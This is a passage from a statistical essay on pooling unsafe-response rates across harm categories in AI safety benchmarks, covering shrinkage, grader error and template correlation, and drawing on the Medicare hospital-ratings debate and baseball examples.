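Taxonomies often break the assumption that leaves under the same parent are exchangeable. DiagSafe, for example, puts animal abuse and gambling under the same parent. Gambling is legal in many countries, so a tester may reasonably expect an AI model to help with it more readily than with animal abuse. For that tester, the two leaves are not exchangeable. If the multilevel model includes this knowledge as a covariate, only the part of each rate that the covariate doesn't explain has to be exchangeable.

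Groupings like this one reflect how designers build taxonomies. For DiagSafe, Li and colleagues extracted 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. They used a language model to merge the provisions into labels, which safety experts then revised. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harmful outputs from 23 AI models, combines the categories in safety standards and developers' usage policies into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Neither team grouped requests by how AI models respond to them. Models may still respond similarly to requests in sibling categories, since developers train them to follow policies that draw similar lines, but testers have to check this with data.

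### How much do parents explain?

The check splits the variation in unsafe rates into a part between parents and a part within them. If siblings are alike, most of the real variation lies between parents, and a parent's average is a good value to pull its leaves towards. If most of it lies within parents, the taxonomy adds little information to the multilevel model.

The calculation has three steps:

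1. Measure how much siblings' observed rates vary around their parent's average, and combine this over all parents.
2. Subtract the average sampling variance, as in the earlier estimate of the between-leaf variance. The rest is the real variance within parents.
3. Measure how much the parents' averages vary, and subtract the part that comes from averaging only a few varying siblings. The rest is the variance between parents.

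Li and colleagues publish unsafe rates for 34 second-level categories under 11 parents, which allows a rough version of this calculation one level above the leaves. They do not list category sizes, but the percentages are consistent with 28 to about 350 prompts per category. The table gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, for four of their 11 AI models.

| AI model | Overall unsafe rate | Observed spread within parents | Spread expected from chance | Real spread within parents | Real spread between parents |
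|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.8% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.9% | 6.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.4% | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.2% | 9.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 8.1 |

Parent categories account for 57% of the real variance for Gemma-4-31B and 53% for Llama-3.3-70B. If parents made no difference, variation between them this large would appear about 1% of the time or less. About half of the variation between Gemma's parents comes from the parent category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whose four subcategories all have rates between 2% and 10%.

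For Qwen3.6-27B, the estimated variance between parent categories is zero, so pulling a category towards its parent's average would be no better than pulling it towards the overall average. The estimate for MiniMax-M3 is slightly higher, but chance alone would produce one at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With only 11 parents, these estimates are imprecise.

Some sibling categories clearly differ. Copyright and trade secrets both fall under intellectual property, but Qwen3.6-27B had an unsafe rate of 22.6% on copyright and 0% on trade secrets. These percentages fit 19 unsafe responses in 84 and none in 49, a gap far too large to be chance if the prompts are independent. Llama-3.3-70B had rates of 49% and 45% on the same two categories, so siblings can be alike for one AI model and different for another.

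Other gaps between sibling categories are weaker evidence of a real difference. Qwen3.6-27B's unsafe response rate was 14.3% on implicit bias and 2.4% on hate speech. The first rate is consistent with only 4 unsafe responses in 28, and a taxonomy with dozens of sibling pairs will contain some gaps of this size by chance.

*HarmProfile* provides less evidence about sibling subcategories despite its size. Its main experiments use one subcategory from each of the 15 categories, so they cannot show how much siblings differ. Ma and colleagues also ran all 57 subcategories on nine AI models and collected 47,500 outputs, about 93 for each combination of AI model and subcategory. However, their scores measure how harmful and varied the outputs are once produced, so an AI model that rarely produces harmful content could score as high as one that often does. The scores therefore cannot replace unsafe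 rates.

### Other ways to group leaves

A multilevel model can pool a leaf's results with other AI models' results in the same leaf, results from earlier versions of the same AI model, or results from leaves with similar prompts, whether or not it also pools by the taxonomy.

Borrowing information across AI models works if the models tend to fail in the same harm categories. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared the failure rates of small models over five harm categories. Excluding one model, the correlation between each pair was between 0.69 and 0.97. Correlations from only five categories are very uncertain, and Pal notes that a value of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

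The 34 DiagSafe categories allow a steadier comparison. Across them, the pairwise correlations between the four AI models in the table above range from 0.30 to 0.72. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B have a correlation of 0.71, so Gemma's rates account for about half of the variation in Qwen's observed rates, while the taxonomy's parent categories account for none of the real variation. These correlations may be somewhat too high as a guide to new requests, because all the AI models answered the same prompts, and an unusually easy set of prompts in one category would lower every model's rate there.

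An AI model's overall unsafe rate can change substantially between versions. When Li and colleagues tested newer releases of four AI models with the same prompts and grader, the rate fell from 29.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 18.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but rose from 18.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 26.8% for Kimi-K3. A multilevel model that pools across versions therefore needs a separate overall level for each version. It can still borrow the pattern across categories from earlier versions if that pattern is stable, but Li and colleagues did not break down the newer releases' results by category, so their figures don't establish whether it is.

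The third option is to measure how similar the prompts are, for example by using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and let leaves share more information when their prompts are closer. Ma and colleagues mapped their harmful outputs this way. Most of the 15 categories formed distinct clusters, but fraud and illicit activity were spread out and partly overlapped with other categories. With this option, the estimate for forged prescriptions could draw on data from both fraud and drugs, whichever parent the taxonomy gives it.

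An AI model can behave differently on similar topics because the form of a request also matters. When Li and colleagues hid harmful requests inside ordinary tasks, each model's unsafe rate was 1.9 to 8.4 times its rate on plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Across the 11 broad categories, Qwen3.6-27B's lowest unsafe rate on disguised requests (12.2%) was higher than its highest rate on the other prompts (9.5%).

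Differences in the share of disguised requests can distort comparisons between categories. Qwen3.6-27B had similar overall rates on misinformation (9.2%) and privacy (8.2%), but the published figures imply that disguised requests made up about 22% of the misinformation prompts and 36% of the privacy prompts. If the share were one third in both categories, the rates would be about 12.2% for misinformation and 7.8% for privacy. Leaf categories with different shares are not exchangeable unless the multilevel model includes a term for disguised requests.

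### A handful of siblings

Even the right grouping may contain too few leaf categories to show whether borrowing information between them is justified. In 2013, Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn argued that cancer trials have this problem when they test a treatment in only a handful of patient subgroups.

The same problem arises for a parent with five leaves of 20 prompts each. Suppose four leaves have a true unsafe rate of 10% and the fifth has a rate of 30%. A standard chi-squared test, which checks whether the observed rates differ by more than chance would explain, would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

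With so few groups, the choice of model can matter as much as the data. *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials* reanalysed a trial with three subtrials of 20 patients each, using one model that borrows information based on how similar the subtrials' treatment effects are and another based on how similar their patients' average responses are.

| Method | Effect in subtrial 1 | Effect in subtrial 2 | Effect in subtrial 3 |
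|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.5 | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| Borrowing by similarity of average responses | 1.7 | 6.3 | 27.5 |
| Borrowing by similarity of treatment effects | 1.3 | 2.2 | 33.3 |

Both models moved the third subtrial's estimate further from the other two, and their estimates for it differ by about 6 points. Three subtrials are too few to tell which model is right.

The amount of borrowing can depend on how well the subgroups agree. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called dynamic borrowing, which starts from a mixture of two priors. One is based on the other patients' results, and the other is weak and centred on no effect. The more closely the subgroup's results agree with the other patients', the more weight the first prior gets and the more the analysis borrows.

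They also recommend a tipping-point analysis, which finds how much weight the other patients' results must get to change the conclusion. A safety tester could do the same for a harm category. Suppose a leaf has 5 unsafe responses in 20, its siblings average 10%, and the tester would accept a rate of 15%. The pooled estimate falls to 15% or below only if the siblings get at least two thirds of the weight. The tester can then ask whether there is a good reason to give the siblings that much weight.

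Dynamic borrowing answers only part of the objection, because 20 prompts also give a poor measure of how similar a leaf is to its siblings. A large benchmark can estimate the typical variation between siblings from all its parents together, but that average does not show whether the five leaves under a particular parent are alike. According to *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, borrowing is justified if investigators expect similar treatment effects. Borrowing across harm categories also has to be justified partly by knowledge of the requests and of how developers trained the AI model.

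### Rates close to zero

Well-trained AI models give no unsafe responses in many leaf categories. The normal approximation then wrongly gives a sampling variance of zero. The problem is worse on the log-odds scale, because a rate of zero has no finite log odds.

A common fix for zero counts is to add a small constant to the counts of safe and unsafe responses, but the result depends on the constant. With 0 unsafe responses in 20, adding 0.5 to both counts gives an estimated unsafe rate of 2.4%, and adding 1 gives 4.5%.

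A binomial model handles zero counts without such a fix, but the prior then largely determines the estimate. The table shows the estimates for a leaf with 0 unsafe responses in 20 under four beta priors.

| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after 0 unsafe in 20 | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
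| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Every row uses the same data, but the upper bound falls from 13.3% to 2.5%. Reporting only the last figure would suggest that the test had ruled out a rate of 3%, when most of the evidence came from the prior.

A multilevel model estimates this prior from the other leaves, which works only if they contain enough unsafe responses. Suppose 100 leaves have 20 prompts each, and 20 of the 2,000 responses are unsafe. If every leaf has a true rate of 1%, those 20 will be scattered, and a leaf with three or more will be rare. If five leaves have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, all 20 will be in those five. The clustering of unsafe responses therefore distinguishes the two cases. But a single parent with one unsafe response in 140 prompts provides almost no information about how much its leaves differ.

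For leaves with rates near zero, the multilevel model needs both a binomial likelihood and a prior that testers have chosen and justified on the scale of rates. Testers should also refit the model with other reasonable priors and report how much the upper bounds change.

### Prompts that share a template

Testers often produce many prompts from a few templates by changing details, such as the name of a drug. If an AI model refuses one prompt from a template, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent one.

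Suppose a leaf has 20 prompts, five from each of four templates, and the responses to two prompts from the same template have a correlation ρ. If each response has variance s², the variance of the leaf's observed rate is

(s² / 20) × (1 + (5 − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for 20 independent prompts. The second is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to adjust for interviewing several people in the same household or on the same street. With m prompts per template, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, it is 3, so the 20 prompts give about as much information as 7 independent ones.

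This makes the estimate much less certain. For 2 unsafe responses in 20, the Wilson interval widens from 3–30% to roughly 1–48%. After 20 safe responses, the upper bound on the true unsafe rate rises from 14% to about 36%.

Ignoring the templates also makes a multilevel model pool too little. In the earlier Beta(2, 18) example, the between-leaf variance and the sampling variance were both 0.0043, so each leaf's own data got a weight of 50%. With a design effect of 3, the sampling variance is 0.0129 and the correct weight is 25%. A tester who assumes independent prompts would see a total variance of 0.0172, subtract only 0.0043, and attribute the remaining 0.0129 to real differences between leaves. This would give a weight of 75%, three times the correct value, and the estimates would keep most of the noise that pooling should remove.

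The prompts in the DiagSafe calculation above are probably not independent, because a language model wrote them in batches of ten for each label, and Li and colleagues made the disguised requests by rewriting plain ones from the same benchmark. A design effect of about 2.5 would be enough for chance to explain all the variation within parents for Qwen3.6-27B. AIR-Bench 2024 similarly includes three versions of each base prompt. A leaf with six base prompts has 18 prompts, which would give as much information as nine independent ones if the versions had a correlation of 0.5.

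Repeated runs of the same prompt cause the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an AI agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each, with success rates that varied widely between tasks and averaged 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the grouping of attempts by task raised it to 7.3, about what 46 independent attempts would give. More attempts per task would barely reduce this error, because most of it came from having only 20 tasks.

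The nested logistic model should include a level for templates. Each template gets its own effect, and the model estimates the variance of these effects from all the leaves together, since four templates in one leaf are too few to estimate it well. If designers reuse a template in several leaves, the template effects should be crossed with the leaves. Otherwise an unusually effective template could make all the leaves that use it look unsafe, and the model might attribute this to the leaves' parent category.

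Designers can also avoid much of the problem by writing more templates. With the same correlation, 20 prompts from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent prompts, almost twice as much as 20 prompts from four templates.

### Grader errors that differ by category

A grader makes two kinds of error. It misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones. If it flags a share s of the unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and a share f of the safe ones (its false-positive rate), and the true unsafe rate is p, the expected observed rate is

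s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same in every leaf, grader errors distort the rates but mostly keep them in the right order. The problem is greater when s and f differ between leaves. Suppose two leaves both have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and the grader catches 90% of unsafe responses in both. It wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in one leaf and 12% in the other, where even a safe answer has to mention weapons or drugs. The observed rates will be about 6.4% and 15.9%.

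The multilevel model treats this gap as a real difference between the leaves, and adding more prompts only makes the estimates converge to the wrong values. False positives matter most when true rates are low. In this example, they account for about 70% of the flagged responses in the second leaf.

Graders do differ in this way. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks by Liu and co-workers, where changing the grader shifted attack success rates by nearly 30 percentage points and graders agreed on only 22% of responses in some categories. Li and colleagues also compared graders with the majority verdict of three human experts on 236 responses. Specialised safety classifiers agreed with the experts on 69% to 87%, language models with a general safety instruction on 81% to 87%, and their own grader, a language model with a separate list of criteria for each prompt, on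 95%.

Even this result cannot show whether the best grader is equally reliable in every category. The grader made errors on 11 of 236 responses, and the sample averaged fewer than three responses for each of the 84 leaves. The overall figure would be the same if all 11 errors were in one broad category.

To correct for grader error, the multilevel model needs human verdicts on a random sample of responses from each category, including responses that the grader judged safe. It can then estimate s and f for each category and use the formula above to relate the true rate to the observed one. The model also needs to pool these error rates, because most categories will have only a few human verdicts. Without human verdicts, researchers cannot tell whether an AI model fails more often in a category or the grader flags more safe responses there.

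The human sample has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 20 safe responses from each of the two leaves above, the grader would wrongly flag an average of 0.4 in the first and 2.4 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 from each, the averages would be 2 and 12, and the difference would usually be clear.

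## How can pooling hide a real failure in one category?

Even with accurate graders and comparable siblings, pooling can produce a hidden failure, which is a leaf whose true unsafe rate is high but whose pooled estimate looks acceptable. Pooling pulls extreme results towards the siblings' average because many extreme results in small samples are partly luck, but it pulls results that aren't due to luck just as strongly.

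### Ten unsafe responses in 20

In the Beta(2, 18) example, the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 has a direct estimate of 50% and a pooled estimate of 30%. The gap is larger for the probability that the leaf's true rate is above 40%. Without pooling, a tester could start from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Adding the 10 unsafe and 10 safe responses gives Beta(11, 11), in which the probability of a true rate above 40% is 0.83. Pooling gives Beta(12, 28), in which it is only 0.09.

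The gap comes from what each method assumes before the test. In a Beta(2, 18) distribution, about 1 leaf in 1,200 has a true rate above 40%, and about 1 in 26,000 has one above 50%. The 10 unsafe responses multiply the odds of a rate above 40% by more than 100, but only to about 1 to 10, because the odds start so low. Under this distribution, it is more plausible that the leaf has a true rate nearer 30% and the sample was unlucky.

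The result also gives a tester no reason to suspect the multilevel model. If the unsafe rates of 314 leaves followed Beta(2, 18), an average of 0.7 leaves would show 10 or more unsafe responses in 20, so one such leaf would not be surprising.

If the leaf's true rate came from the same distribution as its siblings' rates, the pooled probability of 0.09 is correct and the flat prior greatly exaggerates the danger. But the developer may have trained the AI model to refuse the siblings' kinds of request and overlooked this one. In that case the siblings' rates provide little evidence about the leaf, and 0.09 is far too low. Neither the leaf's twenty prompts nor the rest of the benchmark can show which case is true. A few hundred leaves, most with rates below 26%, show roughly where the middle of the distribution lies, but they provide almost no evidence about whether leaves above 40% are as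 rare as 1 in 1,200. That figure comes from the shape of the beta curve, which the tester chose.

The pull is stronger when the other leaves are more alike. If the leaves' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 6.5, this leaf's pooled estimate would be about 13%, even though half of its responses were unsafe. Pooling is therefore most likely to hide a bad category when the AI model behaves well and consistently in nearly all the others.

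A single bad leaf has more influence on the estimated between-leaf variance when the group is small. Suppose a tester estimated that variance from seven siblings alone, and six had 2 unsafe responses in 20 while the seventh had 10. The seventh would raise the variance so much that its estimate would put about three quarters of the weight on its own data and come out at about 41%. Most multilevel models instead estimate one variance from all the parents together, and one unusual leaf among 314 barely changes it.

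### Flagging leaves above 25%

Testers often use leaf estimates to decide which categories need attention. Suppose a team flags every leaf whose estimate is above 25%, and each leaf has 20 prompts. With direct estimates, a leaf needs at least 6 unsafe responses to be flagged. With pooled estimates from the Beta(2, 18) example, it needs at least 9, because 8 would give (2 + 8)/40, which is exactly 25%.

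The table shows what happens to leaves with different true rates.

| True unsafe rate | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, direct | Typical error, pooled | Chance of a flag, direct | Chance of a flag, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 15% | 8.9 points | 6.7 points | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 10.2 points | 11.2 points | 58% | 11% |
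| 40% | 25% | 11.0 points | 16.0 points | 87% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 11.2 points | 20.8 points | 98% | 75% |

A team using direct estimates would flag a leaf with a true rate of 40% in 87% of tests, while a team using pooled estimates would flag it in only 40% of tests. But pooling produces fewer false alarms when nothing is wrong. If all 314 leaves in a benchmark had a true rate of 10%, direct estimates would produce about 3.5 on average, and pooled estimates would produce 0.02.

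Pooling lowers the average error over all leaves but raises the typical error for leaves with true rates above about 27%, and the columns of typical errors show by how much. The direct estimate from 20 prompts has a typical error of at most 11.2 points, whatever the leaf's true rate. The pooled estimate's error has no such limit and grows as the leaf's true rate gets further from its siblings' rates. A leaf where all 20 responses were unsafe would get a pooled estimate of 55%.

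#### A stricter threshold with the same ranking

When every leaf has the same number of prompts and the same parent mean, pooling does not change the order of the leaves, because the pooled estimate, (2 + unsafe count)/40, rises with the count. A team that plans to investigate its ten worst leaves would choose the same ten with or without pooling, apart from ties.

Pooling changes only the point at which a fixed threshold takes effect. With shrinkage weight w, parent mean m and threshold T, the pooled estimate exceeds T when

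direct estimate > T + (T − m) × (1 − w)/w

With w = 0.5, m = 10% and T = 25%, the right-hand side is 40%, so flagging pooled estimates above 25% is the same as flagging direct estimates above 40%. A team could recover all the failures that pooling hid by lowering the threshold for pooled estimates to 17.5%, which only leaf categories with 6 or more unsafe responses exceed. But this would also bring back all the false alarms that pooling had removed.

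Pooling can change the order of leaves that have different numbers of prompts. A leaf with 5 unsafe responses in 20 has a higher direct estimate (25%) than a leaf with 44 in 200 (22%), but a lower pooled estimate (17.5% against 20.9%). The order can also change when leaves have different parents. If the weight is one half, a leaf with 4 unsafe responses in 20 under a parent with a mean of 20% has a pooled estimate of 20%. With the same weight, a leaf with 5 in 20 under a parent with a mean of 10% has a pooled estimate of 17.5%. Covariates can also change the order, because they give each leaf its own predicted value.

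Different leaf sizes also make the hidden threshold different for each leaf.

| Prompts in the leaf | Unsafe responses needed for a direct estimate above 25% | Unsafe responses needed for a pooled estimate above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | impossible |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 9 |
| 40 | 11 | 14 |
| 200 | 51 | 54 |

A leaf with 4 prompts can never exceed the pooled threshold, even if all four responses are unsafe, while pooling barely changes the estimate for a leaf with 200 prompts. A fixed threshold on pooled estimates is therefore harder for small leaves to exceed than for large ones, and readers can't see this in a report that prints only the estimates.

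### Pooled estimates spread too little

A safety team may want to know how many categories are bad, as well as which ones. Pooled estimates give a misleading count because they are closer together than the true rates. In the Beta(2, 18) example, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Noise raises this to about 9.3 points for the direct estimates, and pooling with a weight of one half reduces it to about 4.6. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) describes the general pattern, in which a set of direct estimates varies too much and a set of pooled estimates varies too little.

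Pooled estimates can greatly undercount the leaves with very high or very low rates. If the true rates of 314 leaves follow Beta(2, 18), about 10 leaves have a true rate above 25%. With 20 prompts per leaf, about 17 have a direct estimate above 25%, but fewer than 2 have a pooled estimate that high. About 77 leaves have a true rate below 5%, but the lowest possible pooled estimate is exactly 5%. Direct estimates overcount at the low end too, since about 72 leaves would show no unsafe responses, although only about 5 have a true rate below 1%.

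A report that says "no category exceeds 25%" because no pooled estimate does could therefore be wrong about ten categories. Each pooled estimate may still be the best single guess for its leaf, but a leaf with 6 unsafe responses in 20 has a pooled estimate of 20% and about a 21% chance of a true rate above 25%. Counting only the leaves with estimates above 25% treats that chance as zero. Adding up the chances over all 314 leaves gives the right total of about 10 if the Beta(2, 18) distribution is correct, but it does not show which leaves have true rates above 25%.

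### Medicare's Hospital Compare

The statisticians' report on hospitals responded to a long dispute about this problem. In 2007 Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, introduced a multilevel model for comparing hospitals' death rates on its public website, Hospital Compare. For heart attacks, the website gave the share of each hospital's patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were on arrival. Some hospitals treated only a few heart attack patients a year. The model pulled each hospital's rate towards the national average, and it pulled the smallest hospitals' rates the most.

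Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, calculated how much weight the published figures gave to a hospital's own record. For the smallest fifth of hospitals, the weight was about 5%, so the published rate was almost entirely the rate a typical hospital would have had with the same patients. Even very large hospitals generally got a weight below 50%.

Using the national average mattered because small hospitals tend to have higher death rates. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) analysed 208,157 heart attack patients in 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated death rates in hospitals with few such patients. Adding each hospital's number of heart attack patients to the model significantly improved its predictions.

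#### The statisticians' defence

Medicare's agency then asked a committee of statisticians for advice, and the committee defended pooling in its 2012 report. In the report's example, a hospital admits two heart attack patients, so its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Any of these figures would mislead the public, because the national rate is about 16% and a hospital's true rate is very unlikely to fall outside 5% to 25%. The agency had to publish something for the hospital, and a stabilised figure would usually be closer to the truth.

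The committee had to answer two criticisms in particular. The first was that pooling made hospitals look too similar. Ash and colleagues replied that most of the variation between small hospitals' raw rates was noise, and that a large reduction in that variation is appropriate when the true differences are small. The second was that pooling masked the performance of small hospitals. They replied that unstable estimates need more adjustment, but they also made it a top priority to study adjusting estimates toward a different target, based on each hospital's characteristics.

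They acknowledged that pooling can be less accurate for unusual hospitals, citing an unpublished comparison by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch of Medicare's kind of model with one that estimates each hospital separately. Pooling had a lower squared error on average, but a higher one for hospitals with exceptional performance. Separate estimates were also substantially better at detecting outliers. Some of that advantage may come from a looser threshold. In the example with 20 prompts in every leaf, the threshold explains the whole advantage, because the two methods rank the leaves identically.

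#### Changing the target

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested the proposed change. They fitted several models to two years of Medicare's heart attack records and checked the predictions against the next six months. No one can check the prediction for a single hospital that treated three patients, but the small hospitals together had enough patients for a useful comparison. The team matched each of the 1,302 patients at the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals with five similar patients at the highest-volume fifth.

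| | Deaths within 30 days, low-volume hospitals | Deaths within 30 days, similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model, one national target | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with a target that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The observed gap between small and large hospitals was 8.5 percentage points. Medicare's model predicted only 1.5, while the model with a volume-dependent target predicted 7.7. George and colleagues concluded that the apparently average performance of small hospitals was "a mistake", not a discovery or an assumption. They also criticised a popular reading of the James–Stein result, which guarantees a lower total error only under special conditions, and argued that shrinkage towards a badly chosen target can do a great deal of harm.

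The public ratings changed even more. The team rated a hospital as having high mortality if the whole 95% interval for its rate was above the national average. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. A fuller version of the new model that also included staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures rated 906 of them as having high mortality.

The committee had listed several risks of changing the target. Some small hospitals perform well, and a target based on small hospitals' average would pull their estimates towards those of worse hospitals. Low volume can also be a result of poor quality as well as a cause, if patients avoid a bad hospital. Small hospitals may also look worse partly because the adjustment for illness suits their patients less well. Ash and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected the use of volume, and asked Medicare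 to study it further. George and colleagues also acknowledged the first problem, and suggested adding information that distinguishes the better small hospitals from the rest. As of 2019, according to Silber, Medicare had not appreciably changed its model.

The same mistake can occur in a safety benchmark if the smaller leaves tend to have higher unsafe rates. This could happen if developers' safety training rarely covers the topics that designers find hard to write prompts for. Suppose 30 leaves with 10 prompts each have a true unsafe rate of 25%, while the rates in the rest of the benchmark follow Beta(2, 18). Each small leaf's own data gets a weight of one third, so its pooled estimate averages 15%. Together, the 30 leaves have 300 prompts, enough to estimate their average rate to within about 5 points, so a tester who grouped them would see that 15% is too low.

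A failure in a single leaf is harder to find than Medicare's error, which was detectable because hundreds of hospitals shared it and their size was on record. One bad leaf among good siblings has no such group to reveal the error. A better target helps only if the tester knows something about that leaf, such as earlier AI models' failures in it. Otherwise, a target based on similar leaves can hide a bad leaf or make a good one look bad, just as it can for hospitals.

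### What direct estimates miss

Direct estimates miss real failures too. With 20 prompts, the estimate for a leaf with a true rate of 30% does not exceed the 25% threshold in 42% of tests. As the first section showed, many of the leaves that look worst do so only by chance, and investigating them takes time better spent elsewhere.

Small leaves make this worse. If 100 leaves each have only 5 prompts and a true rate of 10%, about 8 will have a direct estimate of 40% or more. They would rank near the top of the AI model's worst categories, above a leaf with 70 unsafe responses in 200. Pooling would put the larger leaf first, with an estimate of about 33%, compared with 16% for a small leaf with 2 unsafe responses in 5. This order is probably better for a team with time to investigate only a few leaves.

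Testers who distrust small samples often replace pooling with a statistical test, which can hide failures just as well. One common rule flags a leaf only if the whole 95% interval for its own rate is above the threshold. With 20 prompts and a threshold of 25%, the Wilson interval meets this rule only if 9 or more responses are unsafe. Pooling required the same number in the example above, so the team would miss the same failures.

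Silber describes a study from the late 1980s that ranked hospitals by p-value, a measure of how surprising a hospital's death count would be if the hospital were average. Small hospitals rarely have enough patients for a surprising result, so they almost always looked average. Any rule that requires strong evidence before flagging a harm category will likewise tend to miss categories with little data.

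### Which error costs more?

A team has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more real failure. The calculation below uses 314 leaves whose true failure rates follow Beta(2, 18), with 20 prompts each. A leaf counts as a real failure if its true rate is above 25%, and on average 9.7 leaves do. Each row is a rule for flagging leaves, and the figures are long-run averages.

| Unsafe responses needed for a flag | Equivalent rule | Leaves flagged | Real failures among them | Failures missed |
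|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | Pooled estimate above 25% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 6 or more | Direct estimate above 25% | 16.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 or more | Pooled estimate of 17.5% or more | 32.1 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 or more | Pooled estimate of 15% or more | 58.7 | 8.4 | 1.3 |

The pooled threshold of 25% gives the team a short and mostly correct list, but it misses almost nine in ten failures. The direct threshold finds 4.2 more failures but raises 10.8 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if a missed failure is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

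By the same reasoning, if missing a failure is R times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag a leaf when the probability that it is a failure is above 1/(1 + R). With R = 10, the threshold is 9%. A leaf with 5 unsafe responses in 20 has an 11% probability of a true rate above 25%, so the team should flag it. A leaf with 4 has a 5% probability, so the team should not. The first leaf's pooled estimate of 17.5% can be the best guess of its true rate even though the leaf is worth checking again.

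Ash and colleagues recommended a similar rule for the penalties that Medicare charges when too many patients return to hospital. The law penalized hospitals whose ratio of actual to expected readmissions was above 1, so it treated 11 readmissions when 10 were expected the same as 110 when 100 were expected. They proposed using the probability that a hospital's true ratio is above 1 to trigger the penalty or set its size.

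In safety work, a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm, because the first people to find the failure may be users who want to misuse the AI model. A team can generally resolve a false alarm by writing more prompts for the leaf. If the leaf's true rate is 10%, the observed rate on 50 new prompts would exceed 25% only about once in 1,000 times. Following up this way on all 17 leaves that the direct rule flagged would take about 830 prompts, adding 13% to the benchmark's original 6,280.

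False alarms can also cause problems. Tests of AI agents can take hours, and checking responses about biological weapons may require scarce specialists. A developer who responds to a false alarm by training the AI model to refuse more requests may make it less useful, for example to pharmacists who ask how to recognise a forged prescription. Engineers may also stop reading a list if two thirds of its entries are due to chance, as would happen with the direct rule in this example.

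These costs differ between harm categories, so one threshold for the whole benchmark is hard to justify. A team might accept 50 false alarms to find one failure in a leaf about nerve agents, but only two or three in a leaf about gambling. The calculated probabilities also depend on the Beta(2, 18) distribution. If leaves far from their siblings are more common than that distribution implies, the true probability for a leaf with 5 or 10 unsafe responses is higher than the calculated one, and the team should flag more leaves than it would using the table.

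## Which models share information but keep exceptional categories visible?

In the models described so far, pooling pulls leaves of the same size the same fraction of the way towards their parent mean, however far they are from it. This is why the estimate for the leaf with 10 unsafe responses in 20 falls from 50% to 30%. Several methods weaken the pull on distant leaves, choose a better value to pull them towards, or adjust the results afterwards.

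### A limit on how far an estimate can move

The oldest of these methods is the limited-translation rule, which Efron and Morris developed in 1971 and 1972. They pointed out that a Bayesian estimate can be very inaccurate if the true value is far from the centre of the assumed distribution, and they proposed compromises between that estimate and the direct one. Their rule uses the pooled estimate unless it differs from the direct estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors. If the difference is larger, the rule moves the direct estimate toward the pooled one by only that number of standard errors.

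Efron and Morris applied the rule to the 18 baseball players in their 1975 paper. They chose a limit of 0.68 standard errors, which keeps 80% of the reduction in expected total error that the James–Stein formula gives. The limit lowered the maximum expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his own average. The estimate for a player far from the others differs from his own average by the full limit, so its expected squared error is roughly 1 + 0.68², or 1.46, times the sampling variance, however far away he is.

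| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Estimate with the limit | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 40.0% | 29.0% | 35.1% | 34.6% |
| Frank Robinson | 37.8% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Jay Johnstone | 33.3% | 27.7% | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Thurman Munson | 17.8% | 24.4% | 21.8% | 31.6% |

(The James–Stein estimates differ slightly from those in the earlier table because Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to give them nearly equal variances.)

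The limit greatly improved the estimate for Clemente, who really was exceptional, but worsened the estimates for the other three, whose early results were partly luck. Munson's error, already the largest in the group, grew from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors. The total squared error was about 5.8 with the limit and 5.0 without it, compared with 17.6 for the players' own averages. A looser limit that kept 90% of the expected savings reduced the total to about 4.5.

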